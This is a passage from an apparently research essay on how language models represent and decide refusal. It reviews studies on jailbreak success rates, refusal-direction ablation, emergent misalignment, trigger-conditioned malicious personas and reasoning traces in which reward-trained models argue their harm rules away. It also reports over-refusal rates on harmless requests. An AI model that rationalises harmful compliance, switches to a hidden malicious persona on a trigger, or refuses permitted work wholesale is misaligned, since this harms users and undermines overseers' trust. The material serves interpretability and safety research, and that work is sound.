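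Reblitz-Richardson contrasts this with moral content. After 1,000 steps of pre-training, its representation already had a cosine of 0.869 with its fully trained form, and this rose to 0.999 by the end of pre-training. Comparing 0.999 with refusal's 0.155 is somewhat unfair, because the first figure measures change within pre-training and the second measures change across post-training. Across post-training, the cosine is 0.757 for moral content and 0.155, or an angle of about 81 degrees, for refusal.

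That difference is still large, but some of it might reflect where it was measured. Both refusal directions come from the decision token in the chat template, which gets its role mainly from post-training. In the base model, the difference between harmful and harmless requests at that token may have little to do with refusing.

### New features and new uses for old ones

Researchers can also find out what post-training adds by comparing the features of a base model with those of its chat version. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, for this purpose. A crosscoder describes the activity of both models with a single list of features, which makes features that only one model uses easy to identify.

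In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) corrected faults in the crosscoder method and found features specific to the chat model. According to Marks and colleagues, these made up less than 1 percent of all features. Some respond to false information, others to personal questions or to requests that leave out necessary details. Several concern refusal, and Minder and Dumas report that these have different triggers. Similarly, Joad and colleagues found different refusal directions for different reasons to refuse.

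Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active much of the time and to mix several meanings. These features are harder to interpret than those carried over from pre-training, so a short list of readable new features may leave out much of what post-training builds.

There is also evidence that refusal reuses features already present in the base model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of Gemma 2 2B and used it to analyze the chat version. They combined the 64 features that harmful requests activated most, relative to harmless ones, to approximate the refusal direction. Ablating this approximation led the chat model to give unsafe answers to harmful requests about as often as ablating the real direction did. Adding it made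 the model refuse harmless requests about half the time.

When Galichin and colleagues instead picked the 64 features that harmful requests activated most in the base model, adding the resulting imitation produced refusals less than 5 percent of the time. Only five features appeared on both lists. They conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features become active. But the better imitation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the real direction. That leaves about three quarters of the real direction's squared length unexplained, so fine-tuning could also have added something new.

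A refusal direction can thus be unlike any single direction in the base model and still be built partly from features the base model already had. A low cosine similarity with a precursor shows that the combination is new, but not that every component is.

### The Assistant Axis is older than the Assistant

Part of the Assistant's character also predates post-training. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and steered the base versions along it. They had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", which don't identify the speaker. With steering towards the Assistant, the speaker was more often a therapist or consultant and less often someone with a religious purpose. Self-descriptions as friendly, kind or helpful also became more common.

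The axis seems to begin as a direction for helpful people and to become associated with being an AI later. In Gemma, the main directions along which personas differ were nearly identical in the base and chat versions. This comparison probably overstates the continuity, because the base model was run on answers the chat version had written, and similar text would produce similar activity. The steering experiment doesn't depend on that comparison, but it shows only that the base models respond to the direction, not how much they normally use it.

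### What follows from a new mechanism

Refusal could be connected to character even though character is old and the refusal direction is mostly new, because developers refine the Assistant in the same phase in which they train it to refuse. If the readout account is right, post-training connects an existing sense of harm and a newly refined character to a new signal. If the harm gate account is right, it connects only the sense of harm. Under both accounts, and under the training-origin account, we would expect a new direction with a weak precursor, so a cosine of 0.155 hardly favours any of the three.

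If the base model had already had the finished refusal direction and used it equally for assistants, henchmen and technical manuals, that would have been hard for the readout account to explain, because the signal would have existed before the Assistant and worked regardless of character. Refusals by a base model that is playing an assistant don't pose the same difficulty.

The behaviour of Sonnet 4.5 outside the Assistant's turn is stronger evidence. The strictest readout account sets $c = 1$ only while the network is speaking as the Assistant, so the network should continue a dangerous document like any other text. Sonnet 4.5 changes the subject instead. Either that version of the account is wrong for this model, or the change of subject comes from something other than the refusal direction.

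In a looser version, $c$ stands for how active the Assistant's values are, whoever is speaking. This version can account for the document, but it risks being able to account for any result. If every avoidance of harm counts as a sign that the Assistant's values are active, it makes the same predictions as a harm gate.

Measurements in an open model could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would record the refusal signal at the end of a dangerous document that contains no dialogue, then steer the network away from the Assistant in an early layer and check that it still represents the content as harmful. If the signal fell, that would suggest that the Assistant's character influences how the network processes text outside the Assistant's dialogue. If the signal held steady however far they steered the network, the harm gate would be the better explanation.

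## Changing character through training and watching refusal

Steering can put a model in a different state from the one it is in when it plays a persona. Zhong and Li also derived their compliant vector partly from instructions about refusing, and they added it late in the network. Training can avoid these problems. It changes the weights, so a new trait can affect both early and late layers, and researchers can choose examples that never mention harmful requests. If refusal still changes, the examples at least did not directly teach the model when to refuse.

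If the harm-gate account is right, training a model to be patient or considerate should not change its refusals unless the training also disturbs harm detection. The readout, expression-gate and training-origin accounts allow such training to change refusal.

### Sixty-six statements about personality

Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, ran this experiment on Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. They compiled 66 short statements like those in personality questionnaires, such as "I choose words with care". The models learned to agree with 45 statements expressing conscientiousness, agreeableness or emotional stability, and to disagree with the other 21, which express malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up.

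The team used latent adversarial training, which is harsher than ordinary fine-tuning. For each statement $x$ with desired answer $y$, an algorithm first searches for a small disturbance $\delta$ to the model's internal activity that would produce the wrong answer. The training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the right answer despite the disturbance:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\; y\big)$$

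Here $f_\theta$ turns the statement into internal activity, $g_\theta$ turns that activity into an answer, $L$ measures the error, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. Le and colleagues view a chat model as a mixture of personas and expect attacks to work by bringing out a worse one. Training of this kind should keep the model in the conscientious persona when a prompt pushes it toward another.

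Llama 3's average failure rate on six sets of harmful requests fell from 6.9 to 2.6 percent, although no harmful request had appeared in the training. Le and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 3 with the answers reversed, so that it endorsed malice and disowned conscientiousness. They then ran five automated attacks from HarmBench. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded:

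| Attack | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, trained | Llama 3, reversed traits | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimised strings) | 27% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 34% |
| AutoPrompt (optimised strings) | 18% | 0% | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| AutoDAN (templates) | 12% | 0% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| PAIR (rewording) | 25% | 3% | 3% | 15% | 11% |
| TAP (rewording) | 26% | 6% | 38% | 21% | 20% |

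The large effect appears only in Llama 3. In Llama 2, most of the attacks worked nearly as well after training as before.

Reversing the traits made four of the five attacks more successful than against the normally trained model. Le and colleagues conclude that the traits, not just the training procedure, are responsible for the improvement. But compared with the original Llama 3, the reversed version resisted three attacks less well, two of them by only one or two points, and resisted the other two better. If refusal depended closely on the Assistant's concern for others, a model that had learned to endorse malice should have done much worse than the original.

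### More caution or better judgment

A model can fail less often on harmful requests because it judges them better or because it refuses more of everything. To check this, Le and colleagues tested the trained model on about 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. It refused 97.3 percent of them, while failing on 2.6 percent of harmful requests. A model that had adversarial training on harmful requests refused 99.6 percent of the harmless ones, but they give no figure for the original model.

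*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the test set, reports that the original Llama 3 8B refused 69.3 percent of the requests and Llama 2 7B refused 87.4 percent. These rates are high partly because the team kept only requests that at least three leading models had rejected. If the 97.3 percent belongs to Llama 3, training still reduced the share of these harmless requests that the model answers from 30.7 to 2.7 percent.

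A rough calculation shows that general caution could explain the entire drop in failures to refuse harmful requests, without any improvement in discernment. Suppose that the model refuses when its refusal signal exceeds a threshold, and that the signals for harmful requests and for harmless look-alikes follow two bell curves with the same spread. Lowering the threshold enough to raise refusal of the look-alikes from 69.3 to 97.3 percent would cut failures on harmful requests from 6.9 to about 0.2 percent. They actually fell only to 2.6 percent.

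The comparison mixes two test setups. Cui and colleagues used no system prompt, and when they added one asking for safe and helpful answers, refusal of harmless requests rose in all four models they tried, by about 55 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10 in Mistral Large. Some of the gap between 69.3 and 97.3 percent may therefore come from the difference in setup rather than from personality training.

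A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), measured both the original and trained models. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and used only undesirable statements, such as "I insult people", which they trained the model to reject. Attack success fell to near zero. Refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 53 to 66 percent, while adversarial training on harmful requests raised it to 99 percent.

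This is much better evidence that the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. On the same bell-curve assumption, raising mistaken refusals from 53 to 66 percent takes only a small shift in threshold. If the original model had given in to 20 percent of harmful requests (an invented figure), that shift would reduce the rate only to about 12 percent. General caution therefore can't easily explain a fall to near zero, though the 13-point increase in mistaken refusals is still a real drawback.

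### Whether the traits themselves matter

Merzouk and colleagues also trained three other versions of Qwen3-8B, one on the reversed traits, one on randomly shuffled answers, and one on statements about artistic interests, intellect and sociability, which have no obvious bearing on safety. All three could get the success rate of plain harmful requests down to 5 percent or less, but only with a severe loss of general ability. At that level of safety, the main version scored at least 19 percent higher than any of them on a short knowledge test.

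Training a model to agree that it insults people also made it safe by this measure, which I find hard to reconcile with the idea that concern for others made models safe. Perhaps long adversarial training damages a model until it can't write a useful harmful answer, which would fit the loss of knowledge. The remaining evidence for the traits is that consistently teaching the relevant ones achieved the same safety with less damage.

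The training may have taught a habit of saying no, but that is not the whole explanation. Every example in the main version had the same answer, "I do not agree with this statement", and a general tendency towards or away from "no" could already explain several of the side effects of ablation. But training only on desirable statements, where the answer was always "I agree", lowered attack success about as far, again with more damage. The model also did not simply copy a refusal from its instructions. The training prompt offered a stock sentence for declining to answer, as it had for Llama 3 in the earlier study, but attack success on plain requests was 4 percent without it.

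Results on a third model, Mistral 7B, are more informative about how the method works because this model starts with weak refusals, so there was little existing refusal to stabilise. After eight training steps, success rates fell from 78 to 3 percent for one kind of optimised string and from 74 to 1 percent for another. Rates for the two attacks that reword the request fell from 73 to 25 percent and from 68 to 17 percent, and the rate for plain requests fell from 79 to 33 percent.

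The training was most effective against templates and against nonsense strings, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah doubt work by bringing out another character. If the training worked by keeping the Assistant in character, we might expect it to help most against prompts that argue or tell a story, since those could plausibly bring out another character. The result looks more like general resistance to disturbance, which latent adversarial training is meant to produce.

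Latent adversarial training can also change how a model represents refusal. Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared versions of Llama 2 7B and found that this training concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions. The trained model was more vulnerable to ablation of its own refusal direction and less vulnerable to ablation of directions taken from other versions. So if the refusal direction changes after personality training that uses this method, that does not show the new personality caused the change. A fair test needs a control model given the same adversarial training on irrelevant statements, with training stopped before the model loses general ability.

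Merzouk and colleagues propose comparing the direction their model learns for disagreeing with a refusal direction, but they leave that for future work.

### Training a model to stop refusing

The opposite experiment is to train refusal away and look for changes in character. Developers do something like this when they make helpful-only models, which answer every request, often to find out how a model could help someone with bad intentions. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, 2026) studied the practice. According to the summary in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), simple anti-refusal training produces emergent misalignment and an incoherent character, and character training helps to reduce both. Emergent misalignment means that narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

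The persona selection model predicts this, because each harmful answer that training rewards is evidence that the Assistant has a worse character. Character training might help by providing another explanation for the same answers, such as that the Assistant is decent and has a reason to comply.

Ablation gives the network no such evidence, which may be why OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 kept most of their moral judgment. The finding that anti-refusal training breaks the character is therefore compatible with the finding that ablation leaves it intact.

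This damage doesn't always occur, however. When Khursheed and colleagues later rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests in one artificial format, it lied more often, but its rates of the most blatant misalignment stayed near zero. The network may have treated the format as a special case and learned little about the Assistant from it.

*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a different kind of spread. Training Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to stop refusing in one area (cybersecurity or safety) also lowered refusal in untargeted areas such as bias. Areas were more susceptible to this spread if the model's early layers represented them similarly to the targeted area. The study measured only refusal, and a shared harm detector could produce the same result, so the spread is not evidence that the model's character changed.

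Even a large effect of anti-refusal training on character would be weak evidence for the readout account, because the effect runs from refusal to character, and on the readout account character sets the refusal signal. We would expect such an effect if the network learns who the Assistant is from what the Assistant does, whether or not character also sets the refusal signal. Similarly, a man who starts smoking only because someone offered him a cigarette may come to think of himself as a rebel.

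### When narrow lessons produce a worse character

Emergent misalignment can test whether changing a model's character changes its refusals, since the training data often contains no harmful requests. Betley and colleagues (2025) first found it by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) extended the finding to bad advice in many fields and to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a score. According to OpenAI, where the team worked, rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect information or vulnerable code also misaligned it, most strongly in a helpful-only version. Refusal training may have made the Assistant's character harder to change in the ordinary version, or the helpful-only version may have had a worse character to begin with.

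Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare the models' internals before and after the training. Several features that correspond to misaligned personas had become more active. A feature for a toxic persona controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and predicted whether a model would show it. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore the model. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some other features become less active, and that reactivating them can make the model behave well again. In the toy model's terms, the training seems to lower $c$.

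If the readout account is right, refusal should also weaken. But these studies mostly count malicious answers to open-ended questions, which is different from measuring compliance with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models still refused far more harmful requests than models trained to comply did. A model can thus turn hostile in some conversations and keep much of its refusal behaviour. This is weak evidence against a simple readout rule, because the hostile character appeared only some of the time, and the ordinary Assistant may have been the one refusing.

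In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Su, Zhou and colleagues tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B a bad character directly. They had a model told to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, then trained the two models on those answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on answers that were merely incorrect.

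The evil answers produced much more misalignment than the incorrect ones, which left misalignment near zero. The judge ignored errors and counted only clear intent to harm or control people, or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. This may explain the apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, whose incorrect-advice data Su and colleagues used. The models trained on evil answers had not just become worse at answering questions, since they scored about as well as before on a broad knowledge test, while incorrect advice lowered scores.

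The traits carried over from one field to the others, although evil did so less strongly than sycophancy or fabrication. This is more interesting than the finding that a model trained on evil answers gives evil answers, which is not very surprising. Su and colleagues conclude that training can change a stable disposition, which they call character, and that prompts determine when it shows. They don't claim that character is the only hidden variable behind misalignment.

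Training may change which traits a model displays while largely preserving how the network represents personality. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, found that the geometry of personality traits hardly differs between aligned models and versions corrupted by bad training data. If that holds, researchers could measure a trait direction once, before training, and use it afterwards to check how much the character has changed. This would give them a measure of character that doesn't depend on refusal, which a fair test needs.

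### How firmly a trained character holds

Whether training instils a character or only a role matters for all of these experiments. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on eleven personas, including loving, sarcastic, nonchalant and misaligned ones. For each persona, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model then answered questions in character, and they trained the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. Next, the smaller model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and they trained it on the results.

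To test how robust the personas were, the team added instructions such as asking the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. They then used a classifier to identify the persona from the answer. On average, the classifier was more accurate for trained personas than for those created by a system prompt or steering. Models with prompted personas often returned to the tone of the usual helpful assistant.

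In a second test, the trained model received a conversation containing an answer from the original model, followed by the request "tell me more". The classifier's score, where 1 means no mistakes, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the second stage of training, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

Since the classifier recognises personas from their answers, it may largely be detecting style. The team also measured which traits the models preferred to express. Each model chose between two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", without stating its choice, and another model guessed which it had chosen. Before training, the three models ranked about 150 traits rather differently, with an average correlation of 0.44, which rose to 0.87 after training with the loving persona. This goes somewhat beyond style, though choosing to express kindness is different from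 declining to help with a crime.

The paper uses refusal mainly as an illustration. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the original Llama replies only that it can't help. The trained versions also don't tell the user where to buy them, but the caring one suggests healthier approaches, the casual one recommends a doctor, and the sarcastic one accuses the user of hoping to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. Maiya and colleagues describe this as a change of manner rather than content.

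The example fits both the harm gate and the readout account. A harm gate would keep the decision the same while the words change, and on the readout account, a caring character and a sarcastic one can object to the same thing. The misaligned persona, a saboteur that hides malice in seemingly helpful advice, could distinguish the two accounts. If it still refuses harmful requests as often as the original model does, its malice has had little effect on refusal. Researchers should also check whether it refuses out of hostility, since a saboteur might enjoy being unhelpful.

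### Character during training and character during the response

None of these studies shows whether the refusal direction changed. Merzouk and colleagues, Le and colleagues, and Maiya and colleagues judged their models only by their outputs. Wang and colleagues and Su and colleagues also looked inside their models, but they looked for signs of character and did not show how those signs relate to the refusal direction.

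Measuring the signal before and after training would help, but the readout account and the training-origin account both predict a change. To separate them, researchers need cases in which the character that training instilled differs from the one the network is enacting. For a harmful request, the two accounts then predict these signals:

| Character from training | Character during the response | Readout | Training-origin |
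|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | Caring | 1 | 1 |
| Caring | Indifferent | 0 | 1 |
| Indifferent | Caring | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Indifferent | 0 | 0 |

Comparing a model before and after character training usually means comparing the first row with the last, where the accounts agree. The two middle rows require changing the persona without changing the weights. The character training by Maiya and colleagues makes this harder, because a character that resists attempts to break it is also difficult to replace with a prompt.

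One experiment by Su and colleagues suggests a way around this. They trained models on 500 examples in which a short trigger preceded the question and the answer was malicious, and 500 in which the same kinds of question had no trigger and the answer was benign. The models displayed the bad trait when the trigger was present and behaved almost normally without it, with identical weights in both cases. The questions did not explicitly ask for anything unsafe, so the training did not directly teach the models to comply with harmful requests.

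Researchers could give such a model the same harmful request with and without the trigger and record the refusal signal at the decision token. If the signal fell when the trigger brought out the malicious character, while the harm representation stayed the same, that would favour the readout account, and a steady signal would count against it. A rare word would make a better trigger than "persona: evil", which Su and colleagues also used, because alarming vocabulary can raise the refusal signal by itself. The experiment would also need a second model trained to answer the same trigger with a harmless change, such as writing in rhyme, to check whether any learned trigger disturbs refusal.

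## Refusals that are argued out in a reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes out its working in a reasoning trace before it answers. In an ordinary chat model, any evaluation that leads to a refusal has to happen in the network's activity before the first word of the reply. A reasoning model can do part of that evaluation in words, for example by writing that a request is illegal, citing a rule and concluding that it should decline. Researchers can read this text and edit it to see whether the answer changes.

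The trace also affects where to look for a readout. Activity at the end of the prompt can't reflect the result of an argument the model hasn't written yet. If the written argument affects whether the model refuses, its result should appear in the refusal signal at the start of the answer.

### What the prompt settles and what the trace settles

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point at which four open models decide whether to refuse. Three learned to reason through distillation, or imitating a larger model. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about safety policies in its trace. The team generated five traces for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, and five answers for each trace. A language model scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

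If the trace matters, answers that share a trace should vary less than answers that share only a prompt. These are the average standard deviations of the scores:

| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop would appear even if the trace had no influence. Suppose a model complies in one of its 25 answers by chance. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.20. If the answers are split into five groups of five, the standard deviation is 0.40 in the group containing that answer and 0 in the other four, which averages 0.08.

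Prompts that a model sometimes complies with and sometimes refuses are better evidence. When asked for a post arguing that surrogacy should be banned, GPT-OSS-20B complied after two of its five traces and refused after the other three. Ten answers sampled from any one trace hardly differed. The prompt was the same in all five runs, so the network's activity before the first word of the trace was also the same, and the difference must have come from what the model then wrote.

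GPT-OSS-20B refuses most prompts of this kind regardless of which reasoning trace it writes. The prompt alone may determine the refusal, or the model's reasoning may reach the same conclusion every time.

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied when the outcome becomes fixed, using 32 prompts for which the trace determined whether the model refused. They cut the traces off after each sentence and let the model continue. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the first sentence often decided the outcome, while in GPT-OSS-20B it was settled gradually. They suggest that distillation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function, although the two models also differ in size.

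Among the opening sentences the paper lists for the DeepSeek Llama model, those that mentioned a user, a question or a request led to average scores of 0.11 or less. Those that took up the task directly led to averages from 0.18 to 0.99, although the topic was the same and the wording often similar. This is roughly the pattern to expect if refusal depends on the Assistant doing the reasoning, because the first kind of sentence casts the writer as an assistant responding to a request, while the second could come from anyone. But the larger teacher model may have opened its traces differently when it was going to refuse, and the smaller model may have copied the association. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the other DeepSeek model, which had the same teacher.

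### Directions from the prompt and from the trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues also built two refusal directions for each model, one from the marker tokens at the end of the prompt and one from all the tokens of the trace. The cosine between the two was generally low. They ablated each direction and scored the answers to 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse:

| Model | Average score, prompt direction ablated | Average score, trace direction ablated |
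|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.294 | 0.888 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.819 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.604 | 0.498 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.562 | 0.519 |

Only the DeepSeek Llama model shows a large difference. The 0.562 for GPT-OSS-20B is hard to interpret because 40 percent of those runs never finished and counted as 0. Ablating the trace direction also typically lowered scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent of their original value. Refusal is therefore harder to separate from other abilities in these models than in the ones Arditi and colleagues studied.

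The trace direction may capture legal and ethical reasoning as well as the result of the evaluation, since traces that end in refusal use more words about law and ethics. Ablating the direction could therefore weaken the argument in the trace, but it doesn't always remove that argument. In one example, an ablated Qwen3-8B still wrote in its trace that blackmail can be a crime and considered advising against it, then gave an answer full of legal warnings.

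Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, varied the activity and the text separately. They took 100 harmful requests that the DeepSeek Llama model refused and steered it away from refusal, either keeping its original trace or letting it write a new one. They also gave the unsteered model the trace it had written under steering. These are the shares of requests it then answered:

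| | No steering | Steering away from refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 0% | 39% |
| Trace written under steering | 48% | 94% |

The two effects are nearly additive, since 39 and 48 sum to 87. Changing the trace reversed almost half of the refusals without any intervention on the model's activity while it answered, so the text has its own effect.

Steering without a trace produced compliance in 70 percent of cases. Yang and colleagues infer that the original trace had counteracted the steering. That may be right, but they did not test the model with both the trace and the steering removed, so the missing trace might by itself account for some of the 70 percent. They tested one model, and their automatic classifier agreed with human labels on 86 percent of a sample of 50 answers.

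### Altered reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether an argument placed at the start of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning could reverse its decisions. Arguments that a harmless request was harmful produced refusals in 7 of 7 cases. Arguments for complying turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance, and 5 of 10 in a repeat test on the same requests. With so few cases, the rates are very uncertain (the 95 percent interval for 6 of 10 runs from about 31 to 83 percent), but the model's reasoning can clearly change its decision in both directions.

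As the arguments for compliance became more forceful, the activity along the refusal direction also moved towards compliance, as it would if the direction reflected an evaluation made in writing. Reblitz-Richardson also measured the movement along 500 random directions with the same spread as the model's activity, and about one in five moved farther than the refusal direction. New text changes the activity along many directions at once, so the shift is not evidence that the argument worked through the refusal direction. It doesn't rule this out either, because such large changes could hide a real but modest effect.

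It is also unclear why the model followed an inserted argument. The Assistant might have found the argument convincing, or the network might have been continuing a text that already argued for one side, much as a reply that begins by agreeing tends to keep agreeing.

### Training a character, then rewarding it for breaking its rules

Khursheed and colleagues studied arguments the model generated itself. They first trained GPT-OSS-20B on a constitution with five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model did not particularly favour America or those cheeses, so the researchers could use these two rules to check whether the training had worked. Afterwards, the models almost always picked the listed cheese.

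The constitution had three versions. One stated the rules without giving a reason, another declared them binding because the constitution assigns them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America.

The team then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written in an artificial format and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain words. These are the shares of new requests in that format that received seriously harmful answers:

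| | Before the rewards | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-OSS-20B | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained models | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |

Character training slowed the change but didn't prevent it, and the rule against harm seems to have contributed little to the delay. A model trained on a constitution without that rule reached 59 percent halfway through, while the models with the rule ranged from 55 to 64 percent. Before the rewards began, it had also been as reluctant as the other models.

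Perhaps practice in checking requests against any set of rules was what mattered. GPT-OSS-20B wrote its own training examples under instructions to consider the constitution while reasoning, and the team kept those whose reasoning and answers followed the constitution.

The models' traces differed much more than their final answers. Another language model labelled the reasoning before each harmful answer at the end of training. For the character-trained models, 92 percent of these traces contained an argument that the model's rules did not apply, for instance because a crime was not violent or because an improvised blade was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34 percent for the original model after training with the same rewards, and its traces often contained no justification.

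This is partly because the character-trained models more often described the request as harmful, or considered whether to answer it, in their reasoning. They did so in about 86 percent of their seriously harmful answers, compared with 24 percent for the original model. In those cases, the character-trained models interpreted their rules narrowly enough to permit the answer 72 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the original. Both steps therefore occurred in about 62 percent of all seriously harmful answers from the character-trained models and 6 percent of those from the original.

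### An evaluation to get past, or a rationalisation

The character-trained models may have usually checked a request against their rules and refused when they found a violation. If so, they could earn the reward only by arguing that the request was allowed. Training would then have reinforced such arguments, and each argument would have helped the model reach the harmful answer. Having to learn this extra step could also explain the delay.

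Alternatively, the rewards may have taught the network to comply whenever the format appeared. The habit of discussing rules would have survived from character training, and the network would write whatever reasoning supported the answer it was already going to give. The trace would then be a rationalisation of a decision made elsewhere, and the delay would need another explanation.

Bad arguments in a trace are compatible with both readings. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as reasoning towards a desired outcome, for example by stressing the points in its favour and playing down those against it. The paper notes that a trace can be motivated and still accurately record how the model reached its answer.

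In one experiment, researchers rewarded Llama 3 8B for a behaviour and then gave it a constitution that forbade it. In one trace, the model concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would help combat racism. Similar reasoning appeared when the conflict was only about whether to recommend a small reward now or a larger one later. Motivated reasoning can therefore arise without any concern about harm, so its presence is weak evidence of such concern.

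The study by Khursheed and colleagues suggests that the models were rationalising. The character-trained models rarely answered harmful requests in plain words. A crime that is non-violent in the artificial format is equally non-violent in plain words, so its being non-violent can't explain why the models answered one version and refused the other. The format might have made a weak excuse look acceptable, but then the stated reason is at most part of the cause.

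When asked why they preferred a cheese or a company, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution and the model loyal to America cited American interests. But when excusing harmful answers, the models with all three constitutions argued about equally often, and in much the same way, that the harm rule did not apply. If each model had been consulting its own values, the patriotic one should have mentioned America more in its excuses.

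Another result suggests that the text of the trace influences the answer. The team opened some traces with a reminder to check the request against the constitution, and others with a neutral restatement of the problem. In 3,458 paired comparisons, the outcome differed 677 times, and in 524 of those the model refused only after the reminder. Overall, the reminder raised the refusal rate by about 11 percentage points. Most of the harmful answers remained, however, and a model reminded to consult the rules can still argue its way around them.

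Studies of decisions other than refusal show that reasoning models can lean strongly toward one option before they write anything. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models decide whether to use a software tool. A classifier could predict the decision well from the model's internal activity before the first word of the trace. Steering along the direction for using a tool reversed many decisions, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision. One steered model was asked to play a song when its only tool controlled the volume, and it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

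In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. A classifier using a model's activations from before the reasoning trace predicted whether the hint would change the model's answer about as well as a language model that had read the whole trace.

A decision that can be predicted early may still depend on the later reasoning. A lawyer who knows a judge well can often predict a ruling before the hearing, even if the judge listens carefully. The tool experiment is closer to a causal test, but the steering continued while the model wrote, so it could have affected the final choice directly as well as through an early decision. Neither study was about refusal, and the surrogacy prompt shows that at least some refusals are still undecided when the trace begins.

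### Changing the argument and measuring the refusal signal

To separate the two readings, researchers could change the argument and record both the refusal signal and the answer. There are four possible results:

| Refusal signal | Answer | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The written evaluation may act through the refusal direction |
| Stays the same | Changes | The text affects the answer by another route |
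| Stays the same | Stays the same | The text rationalised a decision made elsewhere |
| Changes | Stays the same | The signal responds to the text but does not control this answer |

The first result would need a follow-up in which the researchers change the argument but hold the refusal signal at its original level. If the answer then stays the same, the argument works through that signal. Yang and colleagues came close to this design, but they did not measure how the altered trace affected the signal.

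The altered passages should come from the model's own traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues found requests that the same model refuses after one trace and answers after another. Researchers could swap only the sentences about whether a rule applies between these paired traces, then let the model finish its reasoning. They should leave out the conclusion, because the model might comply just because the inserted text included a decision to comply. Swapping passages of equal length that are irrelevant to the decision would show how much any change of text moves the signal.

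Researchers should also measure the refusal direction at the start of the answer, because the directions from the prompt and the trace differ so much. They should compare any steering with steering along random directions, as in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026).

Even if the argument affects whether the model refuses, the model might be following a rule-checking procedure that has little to do with its character. Researchers could test this using the three constitutions, by adding a sentence to the trace about how a harmful answer would damage trust in American AI. If the patriotic model's refusals depend on its values, that sentence should raise its refusal signal more than it raises the signal of the model that learned the same rules without a reason.
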